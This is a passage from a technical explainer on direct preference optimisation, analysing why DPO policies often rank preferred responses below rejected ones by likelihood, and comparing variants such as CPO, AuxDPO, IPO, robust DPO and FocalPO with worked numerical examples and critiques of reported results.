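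Better calibration on tiers did not make rankings more accurate. On RewardBench's pairs, the 32-billion-parameter ordinal model was 91.3% accurate without the quality labels and 88.9% accurate with them. The paper suggests that the labels, which came from an AI system with simple manual corrections, were too noisy for tasks without a clearly correct answer.

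## Why DPO leaves many wrong rankings in place

A DPO policy serves as its own reward model, so it can rank a preference pair by implicit reward or by likelihood. The implicit reward compares the probability the policy gives a response with the probability the reference model gives it, while the likelihood is the policy's probability alone. The DPO loss depends only on implicit rewards, so it can be low for a pair even when the policy is far more likely to produce the rejected response than the chosen one.

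### One pair, two rankings

Suppose a rater chose the warm answer about the presentation over the blunt one, and the reference model gives the warm answer a log-probability of −120 and the blunt answer −100. Values this negative are normal because every token lowers the total. The log-ratio (the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's) is −20, so the reference model is about 490 million (e^20) times as likely to produce the blunt answer as the warm one.

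With β at 0.1, each rise of 10 in the policy's log-ratio adds 1 to the implicit margin, which starts at zero.

| Policy's log-ratio | Implicit margin | Predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response | Loss | Likelier response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | Rejected, by a factor of 490 million |
| −10 | 1 | 73% | 0.313 | Rejected, by a factor of 22,000 |
| −6.1 | 1.39 | 80% | 0.223 | Rejected, by a factor of 460 |
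| 0 | 2 | 88% | 0.127 | Neither |
| +2.0 | 2.20 | 90% | 0.105 | Chosen, by a factor of 7 |

When training has closed half the gap in log-probability between the two answers, the implicit reward assigns a 73% probability to the warm answer being preferred, and the loss has more than halved. Yet the policy is still 22,000 times as likely to produce the blunt answer. The warm answer could even have become less likely during training. Log-probabilities of −125 for the warm answer and −115 for the blunt one would give the same margin, and both are lower than at the start.

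Benchmarks for reward models usually test DPO policies by implicit reward, which is based on the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's. Chen and colleagues consider the likelihood ranking more important in practice, because users receive responses drawn from the policy's probabilities alone.

### How low the loss must fall

Chen and colleagues prove exactly how low the loss on a pair must be before its likelihood ranking is correct. Let m be the policy's log-ratio, and let c measure how strongly the reference model favours the rejected response:

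m = log(π(y_c|x) / π(y_r|x))

c = log(π_ref(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_c|x))

The DPO loss on the pair is then −log σ(β(m + c)). The theorem states that the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one if and only if

loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

The chosen response is at least as likely as the rejected one when m ≥ 0. Adding c to both sides and multiplying by the positive number β gives β(m + c) ≥ βc. Since −log σ falls as its input rises, this is equivalent to the loss being at most −log σ(βc). Each step is reversible, which proves both directions.

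In the example, c is 20 and the threshold is −log σ(2) = 0.127. If c were 50, the loss would have to fall to 0.007, and if c were 100, to 0.00005. A pair that the reference model ranks correctly by the same amount has a c of −20 and a threshold of 2.13. Its loss starts below that threshold, and the pair stays correctly ranked unless the loss triples.

The average loss can therefore fall a long way without correcting any ranking. For example, one pair might have a c of 20 and another a c of −20. If training raises both log-ratios by 10, the average loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313, but the policy still ranks only one of them correctly by likelihood.

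Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, can leave a wrong ranking in place even when its loss is zero. The loss on a pair is zero when training has raised the log-ratio by a fixed amount, 1/(2τ), where τ is a setting the developer chooses. If c is larger than that amount, the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

### Wrong rankings at the exact optimum

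Even perfect DPO training can leave the likelihood ranking wrong. Under the optimal policy formula given earlier, training adds (1/β) · log(α / (1 − α)) to the reference model's log-ratio, where α is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. If β is 0.1 and the reference log-ratio is −20, α must exceed about 88% for the chosen response to become the more likely one. Training adds 13.9 when α is 80% and 22.0 when it is 90%.

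At 80% agreement, the optimal policy's implicit margin is 1.39, which matches the raters' rate of agreement exactly. The margin would have to reach 2 to make the two answers equally likely, and go above 2 to rank the preferred answer higher. But a margin of 2 already implies 88% agreement, which is overconfident. For this pair, the implicit reward therefore cannot be calibrated while the likelihood ranking is correct.

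A wrong likelihood ranking is not necessarily a failure of DPO. At this β, an 80% preference is too weak to overturn odds of 490 million to one, and RLHF with a perfect reward model would arrive at the same odds as DPO. A developer who finds this too conservative can lower β. At 0.05, 80% agreement adds 27.7 to the log-ratio and reverses the order, but the policy then also moves further from the reference model on other pairs.

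*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) extends the result to ranked lists of several responses and to other ways of measuring distance from the reference model. Under its conditions, the optimal implicit rewards rank the responses correctly. The likelihoods correctly rank two responses next to each other in the list only if their reward gap divided by β is at least as large as the reference model's bias towards the worse one.

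### What the experiments of 2024 found

Chen and colleagues measured how often 16 openly available language models ranked responses correctly by likelihood, using up to 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. Most models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, including those already trained on preferences. Tulu-2-7B ranked 46.7% of Anthropic's test pairs correctly before DPO and 46.1% after. The main exception was a synthetic dataset on which some models exceeded 90%, after an adjustment for length. The scores of 1–4% on UltraFeedback are not comparable with the others, because a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, which random guessing achieves 4% of the time.

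Chen and colleagues compared these results for four preference-trained models with the accuracy that perfect training would give. They used a dataset with four human votes per pair and calculated this ideal accuracy for five values of β from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the median. "Per token" means they averaged the log-probability over a response's tokens to adjust for length.

| Model | Accuracy per token | Ideal per token | Accuracy for whole responses | Ideal for whole responses |
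|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points, but some of the ideal accuracies look too high. Chen and colleagues entered a unanimous vote as 99.9%, which adds only 0.69 to the log-ratio at a β of 10. That reverses a wrong ranking only if the reference model makes the rejected response less than about twice as likely as the preferred one. Yet Zephyr's ideal accuracy for whole responses is 90% at this β, while the model it started from ranked only about 42% of pairs correctly. Nearly half of all pairs would have had to be misranked by less than that factor of two, which is implausible for whole responses of different lengths. At a β of 0.1, a unanimous vote adds 69, so a high ideal accuracy is more believable.

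Chen and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B three times each with DPO on Anthropic's preference data and following 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss fell steadily, mostly because the implicit margin widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Developers would normally stop training when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest. At that point, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the Pythia model's initially wrong rankings. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

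All these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the training runs used a single dataset. The theorem does not depend on model size, but a newer model could correct a quite different share of pairs.

### Why the better answer can be less likely

Among the pairs Chen and colleagues list, the one with the largest c comes from a conversation about VPN services. The user ends by saying they will check a review site to see whether a service is trustworthy. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice on comparing services, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model assigns the rejected response a log-probability 457.6 higher than the chosen one.

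Much of this difference comes from length. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which helps explain why the models in the table scored below 50% on whole responses and slightly above 50% per token. If the answer with a log-probability of −120 had 100 tokens and the one with −100 had 50, their per-token averages would be −1.2 and −2.0, and the ranking would reverse. But Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample responses from length-adjusted probabilities, so the per-token ranking may be a poor guide to what the model will produce.

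The probability of one exact wording is also a poor guide to the kind of answer a user will get. Suppose a policy gives warm advice 90% of the time, spread evenly over a million wordings, and blunt advice 10% of the time, spread evenly over a thousand. Each blunt answer is then about 110 times as likely as each warm one, although the policy is nine times as likely to give warm advice as blunt advice. DPO may therefore greatly change a policy's usual behaviour without reversing the rankings of the exact responses in its training data.

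Length only partly explains the result for the VPN pair. Its average loss over the three runs rose from 0.693 to 3.05 during training, so even the implicit reward moved in the wrong direction, with DPO making the short reply more likely relative to the long one. This may be because other pairs taught the model that a brief, polite reply is a good way to end a conversation.

#### Ranking accuracy and win rate

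Correcting more rankings does not necessarily produce better responses. Chen and colleagues also measured the win rate, how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's responses to the reference model's. Early in DPO training, the win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Later, as the policy moved further from the reference model, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving.

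In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied c in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. With a factor of 0, the example pair would start at a loss of 2.13 and reach a tie at 0.693, so an ordinary reduction in the loss would correct the ranking. Lowering the factor weakened the reference model's influence and made rankings easier to reverse, but it also let the policy move further from its starting point. At that distance, better ranking no longer went with a higher win rate. They suspect that pushing the implicit margin too far damages abilities that the model acquired before preference training, and they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

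### The condition for DPO and RLHF to be equivalent

Yang and colleagues see wrong likelihood rankings as a flaw in DPO's theoretical basis. They start from the fact that RLHF's optimal policy makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one only if

reference model's log-ratio > −(true reward gap) / β

In the example, the right-hand side is −13.9 at 80% agreement and −22.0 at 90%, so the reference model's −20 fails the condition at 80% and meets it at 90%. Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the dataset meets this condition. They argue that when a pair fails it, RLHF produces a compromise that favours the rejected response, while DPO keeps increasing the chosen response's advantage relative to the reference model.

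In the "only if" half of the proof, Yang and colleagues take RLHF's optimal policy, raise the log-ratio of one failing pair slightly and show that the DPO loss goes down. This assumes that every label on that pair favours the same response. But with 80% agreement, the Bradley-Terry model implies that a fifth of the labels favour the other response. Raising the log-ratio above −6.1 would then increase the loss on those labels by more than it reduced the loss on the rest. DPO's optimum is then the same as RLHF's, whichever response the reference model favours.

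With one-sided labels, RLHF and DPO would also differ on pairs that meet the condition, because DPO's log-ratio could grow without limit there. The condition correctly identifies the pairs that RLHF's optimal policy ranks wrongly by likelihood. But the two objectives differ because the labels leave out the raters who disagree, not because the reference model favours the wrong response. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues themselves describe RLHF's wrong ranking as the optimal compromise for its stated objective, though they add that the problem does not show in DPO's loss curve.

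Real datasets often have only one label per pair. In that case, unlimited DPO training on a sufficiently flexible policy would eventually put every pair in the labelled order. In practice, pairs can get stuck partway, with a log-ratio between −20 and 0 in the example. Yang and colleagues call this region the "undesirable solution space" because the policy has improved on the reference model but still gives the rejected response a higher probability. Pairs stay there partly because DPO gives a pair less weight in the gradient as its implicit margin grows. Variants such as FocalPO change this weighting.

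For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the training pairs failed the condition. This figure depends heavily on the size of the reward gaps. The average gap was 0.02, which corresponds to a preference of 50.5%. Divided by β, that gap is 0.20, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7. With gaps this small, a pair almost always fails when the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. If 90% of raters agreed on every pair and the log-ratios followed a normal distribution, about 28% of pairs would fail.

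#### A loss that demands the right order

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which subtracts an extra margin k inside the DPO loss:

−log σ(β(m + c) − k)

k = γ · (1/π_ref(y_c|x) + 1/π_ref(y_r|x))

The implicit margin now has to exceed k before the loss falls below 0.693. In the example with 80% agreement, a k of 0.61 would raise the optimal implicit margin from 1.39 to 2.0 and make the two responses equally likely. The raters' agreement computed from the implicit margin alone would then be too high, but subtracting k first would give the correct 80%.

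The formula for k cannot apply literally to the probabilities of whole responses. For a response with a log-probability of −120, 1/π_ref is about 10^52, yet the experiments set γ to 0.25, so they presumably used rescaled probabilities, such as per-token averages.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods and tested the resulting models on two benchmarks in which a language model judges their responses against a baseline's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. SimPO uses no reference model.

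| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 14.2% | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 24.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 23.5% | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 25.2% | 26.6% | 32.6% |

CPO has a small advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The advantage is clearer on Arena-Hard, where their 90% confidence intervals do not overlap, although CPO's interval overlaps SimPO's.

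The differences were much larger when the reference model was deliberately made worse. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO or CPO on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. DPO also left more pairs in the undesirable region. A stronger push away from the reference model evidently helps when that model has been trained on rejected responses.

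Another comparison suggests that CPO's margin does more than cancel the reference model's wrong preferences, which makes it less likely that the corrected order alone explains the gains. Yang and colleagues tested a version of DPO that sets the reference model's log-ratio to zero whenever it is negative. For the example pair, this also moves the tie to a loss of 0.693. This version's length-controlled win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same, newer judge.

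Forcing the policy to follow every label also causes problems when labels are wrong or people disagree. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CPO may amplify biases in the preference data and suggest a smaller γ when developers trust the data less.

### How DPO can create a wrong ranking

DPO can also create wrong rankings that were not in the reference model. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can happen even with unlimited honest comparisons and a perfect optimiser. A language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others. As a result, there may be no parameter setting that produces implicit rewards matching what people want.

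Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1

The reference model has θ = 0, so A, B and C are equally likely. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and the implicit margins are βθ for A over C, −βθ for B over C, and 2βθ for A over B. The policy cannot rank both A and B above C, because the first two margins either have opposite signs or are both zero.

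Suppose almost all comparisons are between A and C. The true reward gap is 1, so people choose A 73% of the time, and DPO fits this by setting βθ to 1. The implicit margin of A over B is then 2, so the policy predicts that people prefer A to B with 88% probability. In fact only 27% do, so fitting accurate labels for A and C has produced a confident ranking error on A and B.

With β at 1, the resulting policy produces A 67% of the time, B 9% and C 24%. B, the best response, has become the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with accurate rewards and the same one-parameter policy would give A 9%, B 66% and C 25%, for an average reward of 2.42. RLHF does better because its second stage maximises average reward, whereas DPO fits the policy to whichever comparisons are in its dataset.

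This can happen even when the data are only moderately lopsided. If the dataset has equal numbers of comparisons of A with B and of B with C, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of A with C are about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. With equal numbers of all three, it correctly favours B. A policy with two free parameters could match all the rewards, so the frequencies would no longer matter.

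Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It adds a free variable to the implicit reward of every response in the training data, and penalises combinations of these variables that would change RLHF's solution when the policy stays close to the reference model. In the example, that means adding the same amount to A and B. Adding 1.5 to both and setting βθ to −0.5 gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 2 relative to C, which matches every comparison exactly. The policy then moves towards B however often each pair occurs.

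Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO reduced accuracy in several subjects, such as history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. When they trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions and tested on other MMLU-Pro questions, the gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller, with accuracies of 46.6% and 52.0%.

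These results fit the theory but do not show that limited flexibility caused DPO's errors. AuxDPO gives each training pair two extra variables, which could also compensate for mistaken labels or reduce overfitting. A model with billions of parameters can represent far more reward functions than the model in the example. The experiments also do not measure how often limited flexibility causes a large language model to reverse a ranking.

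### How implicit rewards rank new responses

Every DPO policy contains an implicit reward, which developers can use to score responses outside the training data. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compared such scores with those of ordinary reward models on 1,097 sets of four responses. Language models wrote the responses in each set in four styles that varied in features such as formality and length, then wrote a prompt for each response that made it the best of the four. In one set about armed robbery, a short, formal response fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one fits a safety workshop for teenagers.

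This design prevents a model from doing well by always favouring the same style. Every response is the right choice for one prompt and the wrong choice for three others, so a model that ignored the prompt would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four responses 25% of the time.

The closest comparison is between two 8-billion-parameter models built on the same underlying language model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.

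| | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy in picking the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the prompt | 50% | 25% |
| Implicit reward of the DPO policy | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Separate reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |

On both measures, the implicit reward improved on the prompt-blind baseline by less than half as much as the separate reward model did. It also did worse than the separate model in all four areas tested: chat, writing, reasoning and safety. These tests use the ranking that DPO trains directly, so the reference model's bias towards particular wordings cannot explain the poor results. Yang and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who similarly reported that implicit rewards generalise worse than explicit ones when responses differ from the training data.

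One possible reason is that a separate reward model can use all its parameters for scoring, while a DPO policy must use the same parameters for its implicit reward and for generating text. The comparison of the two Tulu models does not test this explanation. Separate reward models are also unreliable on this task, since the best of the 24 systems that Zhou and Li tested ranked only 70% of pairs correctly. The benchmark covers style preferences expressed in prompts that language models wrote, and the gap between implicit and explicit rewards could differ on questions of accuracy or requests from real users.

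## How DPO treats pairs it ranks confidently wrong

During DPO training, the pairs that the implicit reward most confidently ranks against their labels have the most influence on the policy. This focuses training on the policy's worst mistakes when the labels are right, but a single wrong label can outweigh 50 correct ones. Researchers disagree about how to handle such pairs, with proposals ranging from reducing their influence to training on little else.

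### The weight of a pair in the gradient

Write M for the implicit margin, so that the DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(M). The slope of the logistic function at M is σ(M) · σ(−M), so the slope of the loss is −σ(−M). The reference model never changes, which means that the policy affects M only through β times its log-probabilities of the two responses. The gradient of the loss is therefore

−β · σ(−M) · [∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x)]

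A training step moves against the gradient, and the term in brackets directs it towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−M) is the pair's weight and, as with a reward model, equals the probability the model assigns to the reverse of the labelled order.

| Implicit margin | Predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 0.98 |
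| −2 | 12% | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| +2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| +4 | 98% | 0.02 |

A pair with a margin of −4 has about twice the weight of an undecided pair and 55 times the weight of a pair with a margin of +4. Suppose a dataset has 900 correctly labelled pairs with a margin of +2 and 100 mislabelled pairs with a margin of −2. The mislabelled pairs then account for 45% of the total weight. If the margins widen to +4 and −4, their share rises to 86%.

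The large weight DPO gives to pairs it ranks confidently wrong can be harmless when the policy cannot tell correctly labelled pairs from mislabelled ones. If 90% of the labels are correct, the gradients from the two groups cancel at a margin of 2.2, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 90%. However, a policy that can recognise individual pairs will go on to fit the wrong labels too.

DPO can give a pair a high weight and still fail to correct it. The VPN conversation that Chen and colleagues followed moved in the wrong direction during training and ended with a weight of about 0.95.

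The weight also does not depend on the likelihood ranking. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however strongly the policy favours the rejected response. In the earlier example of the warm and blunt answers, the weight falls to 0.27 by the time training has closed half the gap in log-probability, so DPO's updates weaken long before they reverse the ranking.

### Labels that a reward model contradicts

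The harm this weighting does depends on how many labels are wrong. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, looked for suspect labels in five public DPO datasets, the largest of which has about 273,000 pairs. They scored both responses in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Conflicts between the scores and the labels were rarer in the fifth, a set of programming examples in which the rejected code contains planted bugs.

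Even if every label recorded an honest choice, a perfectly calibrated FsfairX with an average confidence of 75% would rank a quarter of the pairs against their labels, so these conflicts do not prove that 20–30% of the labels are wrong.

Many pairs are also close to ties. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 often gave both responses the same score, and the choice between them was then arbitrary. FsfairX is not an independent check on the labels, because its training data included UltraFeedback, which also overlaps substantially with TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues tried a second reward model on two of the datasets and found a similar spread of score gaps, but the two models may disagree with the labels on different pairs.

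Dropping the contradicted pairs helped. When trained on the filtered version of TuluDPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 54.0% to 54.9% on average over 14 benchmarks, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 59.6% to 60.5%. Both models also improved on the other four datasets. Wrong labels would explain these gains, but so would arbitrary labels, or correct labels that are too hard for models of this size to learn from.

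A mixture of the datasets filtered only for agreement with the reward model scored 51.7% and 57.8%, below unfiltered TuluDPO. The final mixture, which did better than TuluDPO, was also selected for clear prompts and a balance of tasks.

### Why margins grow without limit

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2023) shows that DPO can go wrong even when labels contain no noise. If everybody prefers the chosen response, the log-odds of that preference are infinite, and the optimal policy never produces the rejected response, whatever the value of β, the coefficient that should keep the policy near the reference model.

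Raising the preference probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the required reward margin. With β at 0.1, the policy must raise the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a further factor of about 11 billion.

When a pair has only one label, both DPO and a separate reward model are trained as if the preference were unanimous. But Azar and colleagues point out that reward models usually fit their data imperfectly, which keeps the reward gaps finite and the policy closer to the reference model.

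A large margin doesn't require the chosen response to become more likely. Suppose the reference model splits its probability equally among three responses: the chosen one, the rejected one and a third that is not in the dataset. A trained policy could give 0.1% to the chosen response, 10^−20 to the rejected one and 99.9% to the third. With β at 0.1, the implicit margin is 3.9 and the loss is only 0.02, although the policy almost always produces a response that nobody has judged.

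*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO's loss permits such degenerate policies even at its minimum. In practice, both responses can become less likely, plausibly because they share many words and phrases, so lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. The probability they lose goes to other text.

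Unbounded margins can also make training unstable. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of DPO that uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. The loss favours a larger implicit margin on the stronger pair than on the weaker one. Because the weaker pair's margin could grow without limit, the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode. The researchers solved this by limiting that margin to a fixed range and computing it with a slowly updated copy of the policy.

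### Losses with a finite target

Azar and colleagues' own remedy is IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared distance:

(M/β − 1/(2τ))²

M/β is the amount by which training has raised the log-ratio of the chosen response to the rejected one. If τ equals β, IPO's loss is lowest at an implicit margin M of 0.5, and a larger margin increases the loss. When a share s of the labels favours a response, the margin that minimises the expected loss is s − ½. For 80% agreement this margin is 0.3, which the logistic function would convert to a probability of 57%. IPO's margins are therefore finite, but they are not calibrated under the Bradley-Terry formula.

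Label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, assumes that any label may be wrong with probability ε:

−(1 − ε) log σ(M) − ε log σ(−M)

Label smoothing subtracts ε from every pair's weight, which becomes σ(−M) − ε. The smoothed loss for a single label is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 when ε is 10%. Above that margin the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin.

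Robust DPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), starts from the same assumption but corrects for it in the opposite direction:

[−(1 − ε) log σ(M) + ε log σ(−M)] / (1 − 2ε)

The robust DPO loss, averaged over many labels, equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels when random errors flip a share ε of the labels. Suppose 87.5% of people prefer a response and errors flip 10% of the labels, so the observed share is 80%. Robust DPO recovers the true 87.5%, while label smoothing moves the prediction further from the true share, to 74%.

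The next table compares the losses with ε at 10% and τ equal to β. IPO's slope has a different scale, so its row is rescaled to match DPO's slope at zero.

| Loss | Weight at −4 | Weight at 0 | Weight at +4 | Best margin, one label | Best margin, 80% of labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | No limit | 1.39 |
| Label smoothing | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.08 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| Robust DPO | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.14 | No limit | 1.95 |
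| IPO | 4.50 | 0.50 | −3.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Robust DPO is right on average, but it gives a pair with a single label even more weight than DPO does. IPO limits margins most tightly, but it gives a pair with a margin of −4 nine times the weight of an undecided pair, compared with about twice for DPO. Limiting the margin protects against overconfidence in the label's direction but does little against a wrong label.

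Smoothing can also vary from pair to pair. Replacing 1 − ε with an estimate of the share of people who would choose the labelled response gives the soft-label loss described earlier for reward models. The best margin is then 0.4 for a 60% preference and 2.9 for a 95% one. This confidence-aware smoothing depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If they come from an overconfident reward model, the policy will learn the same overconfidence.

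Fisch and colleagues take the target from a reward model directly. Their distillation loss is the squared difference between the implicit margin and the reward model's score gap:

(M − [r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)])²

The best margin equals the score gap, so it is finite, and it can be negative if the reward model disagrees with the label. This lets evidence from many similar pairs override one odd label. But if the reward model scores the false answer about the US election 4 points above the honest one, the policy is trained to prefer the false answer by a margin of 4. Fisch and colleagues therefore also train against a family of reward models, hoping that at least one is reasonable. They report that this makes the policy more robust when the training preferences are skewed.

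### FocalPO and the pairs a policy already ranks correctly

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, reduce the weight of contradicted pairs directly. They adapted focal loss, a method from image recognition that multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^γ to emphasise examples the model gets wrong. FocalPO turns this emphasis round. With p = σ(M), the loss is

−p^γ log p

When p is close to 1, the extra factor is also close to 1 and changes little. As p approaches zero, so does the factor. Differentiating the loss gives a pair the weight

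p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ log p)

where 1 − p is DPO's weight and the other two factors reduce it. Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.05 in their main experiments.

| Implicit margin | DPO weight | FocalPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At this setting, FocalPO reduces DPO's emphasis on wrongly ranked pairs but does not reverse it. The weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, where the policy gives the chosen response only a 10% chance of being preferred. The paper describes the curve as bell-shaped, with the highest weights at margins close to zero, but moving the peak to zero would take a γ of about 0.42. The paper also says that the method shifts the focus to pairs the model already ranks correctly, but a pair at −1 still has about two and a half times the weight of a pair at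 +1, and no correctly ranked pair gets more weight than under DPO.

The paper first derives a different factor, (1 − p)^(−γ), and replaces it with p^γ partly because the original often produced undefined gradients. The two losses behave differently, although the paper calls the replacement an approximation. With γ at 0.05, the original would give weights of 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02 at margins of −4, 0 and +4, the same as DPO's to two decimal places, so all the damping comes from the replacement.

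The argument for FocalPO also mixes two measures of ranking. Liu and colleagues start from Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects wrong rankings, and infer that effort on these pairs is wasted. But Chen and colleagues measured rankings by likelihood, whereas DPO and FocalPO weight pairs by implicit margin. A pair can therefore be ranked correctly by implicit margin but wrongly by likelihood.

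To test the idea, Liu and colleagues compared FocalPO with a version that emphasises wrong rankings through the factor (1 − p)^γ. That version did worse than DPO, while FocalPO did better. But the comparison was uneven because they set γ to 1 for that version and to 0.05 for FocalPO. The larger setting halves the weight of a pair at +1, while FocalPO takes only an eighth off the weight of a pair at −1. The size of the change may explain the poor result as much as the emphasis on wrong rankings does.

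The main experiments used Llama-3-Instruct (8 billion parameters) and a Mistral model (7 billion). Language models judged the responses against those of older GPT-4 models.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 47.5% | 48.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama, SimPO | 47.5% | 53.7% | 33.8% |
| Llama, FocalPO | 49.8% | 54.7% | 34.6% |
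| Mistral, DPO | 18.6% | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral, SimPO | 21.4% | 21.5% | 17.0% |
| Mistral, FocalPO | 20.1% | 22.5% | 17.1% |

FocalPO beat DPO in all six comparisons and SimPO in five. Most of the differences are small, the exception being a 6.5-point gain over DPO in the Llama model's length-controlled win rate. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a win rate near 34% has a standard error of about two points from sampling alone, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

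Even that gain is hard to attribute to confident ranking errors. For Mistral, Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01, so a margin of −4 would require the log-ratio to fall by 400. Most margins probably stayed much closer to zero, where the FocalPO and DPO weights differ by around a tenth. The benchmarks also measure the quality of responses, not how many pairs each method ranked correctly.

FocalPO worsens calibration. If 80% of labels favour one response, DPO's loss is lowest when the model predicts 80%, while FocalPO's is lowest at about 82%, because it gives less weight to the dissenting labels. The bias is small at this setting, but it means that FocalPO treats a real minority opinion partly as an error. FocalPO also sets no upper limit on the margin for a pair with a single label.

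### Selecting the difficult pairs instead

The opposite policy, training only on the pairs that look hardest, can also succeed. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a model already trained with DPO to compute an implicit margin for every pair. They then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins.

Qi and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns pairs with margins near zero, where the model is undecided. They state that DPO's weight peaks at ½ when the margin is zero, but two equations later they correctly give a limit of 1 for large negative margins. The argument holds only if there are no negative margins. In practice, they rank pairs by signed margin, so the pairs whose labels most strongly contradict the selecting model come first. If that model disagreed with as many labels as FsfairX did, the selected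 tenth would contain only contradicted pairs and no undecided ones.

Training on this subset produced good policies, although one would expect many of its pairs to be mislabelled. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the same starting model.

| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
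| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The hardest tenth of the pairs beat a random tenth on all four datasets, by about one point on average. The random tenth did almost as well as the full data, which makes the hardest tenth's success against the full data less impressive. SDPO, a method that prefers pairs with large margins, averaged 17.2%, which was worse than random selection.

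Reward models gained less from the selection. Only one of the four datasets gave a higher overall RewardBench score when the models were trained on its hardest tenth rather than all of it. On Skywork's data, reasoning accuracy fell from 84% to 61%. The hardest pairs may have contained too few examples of some skills.

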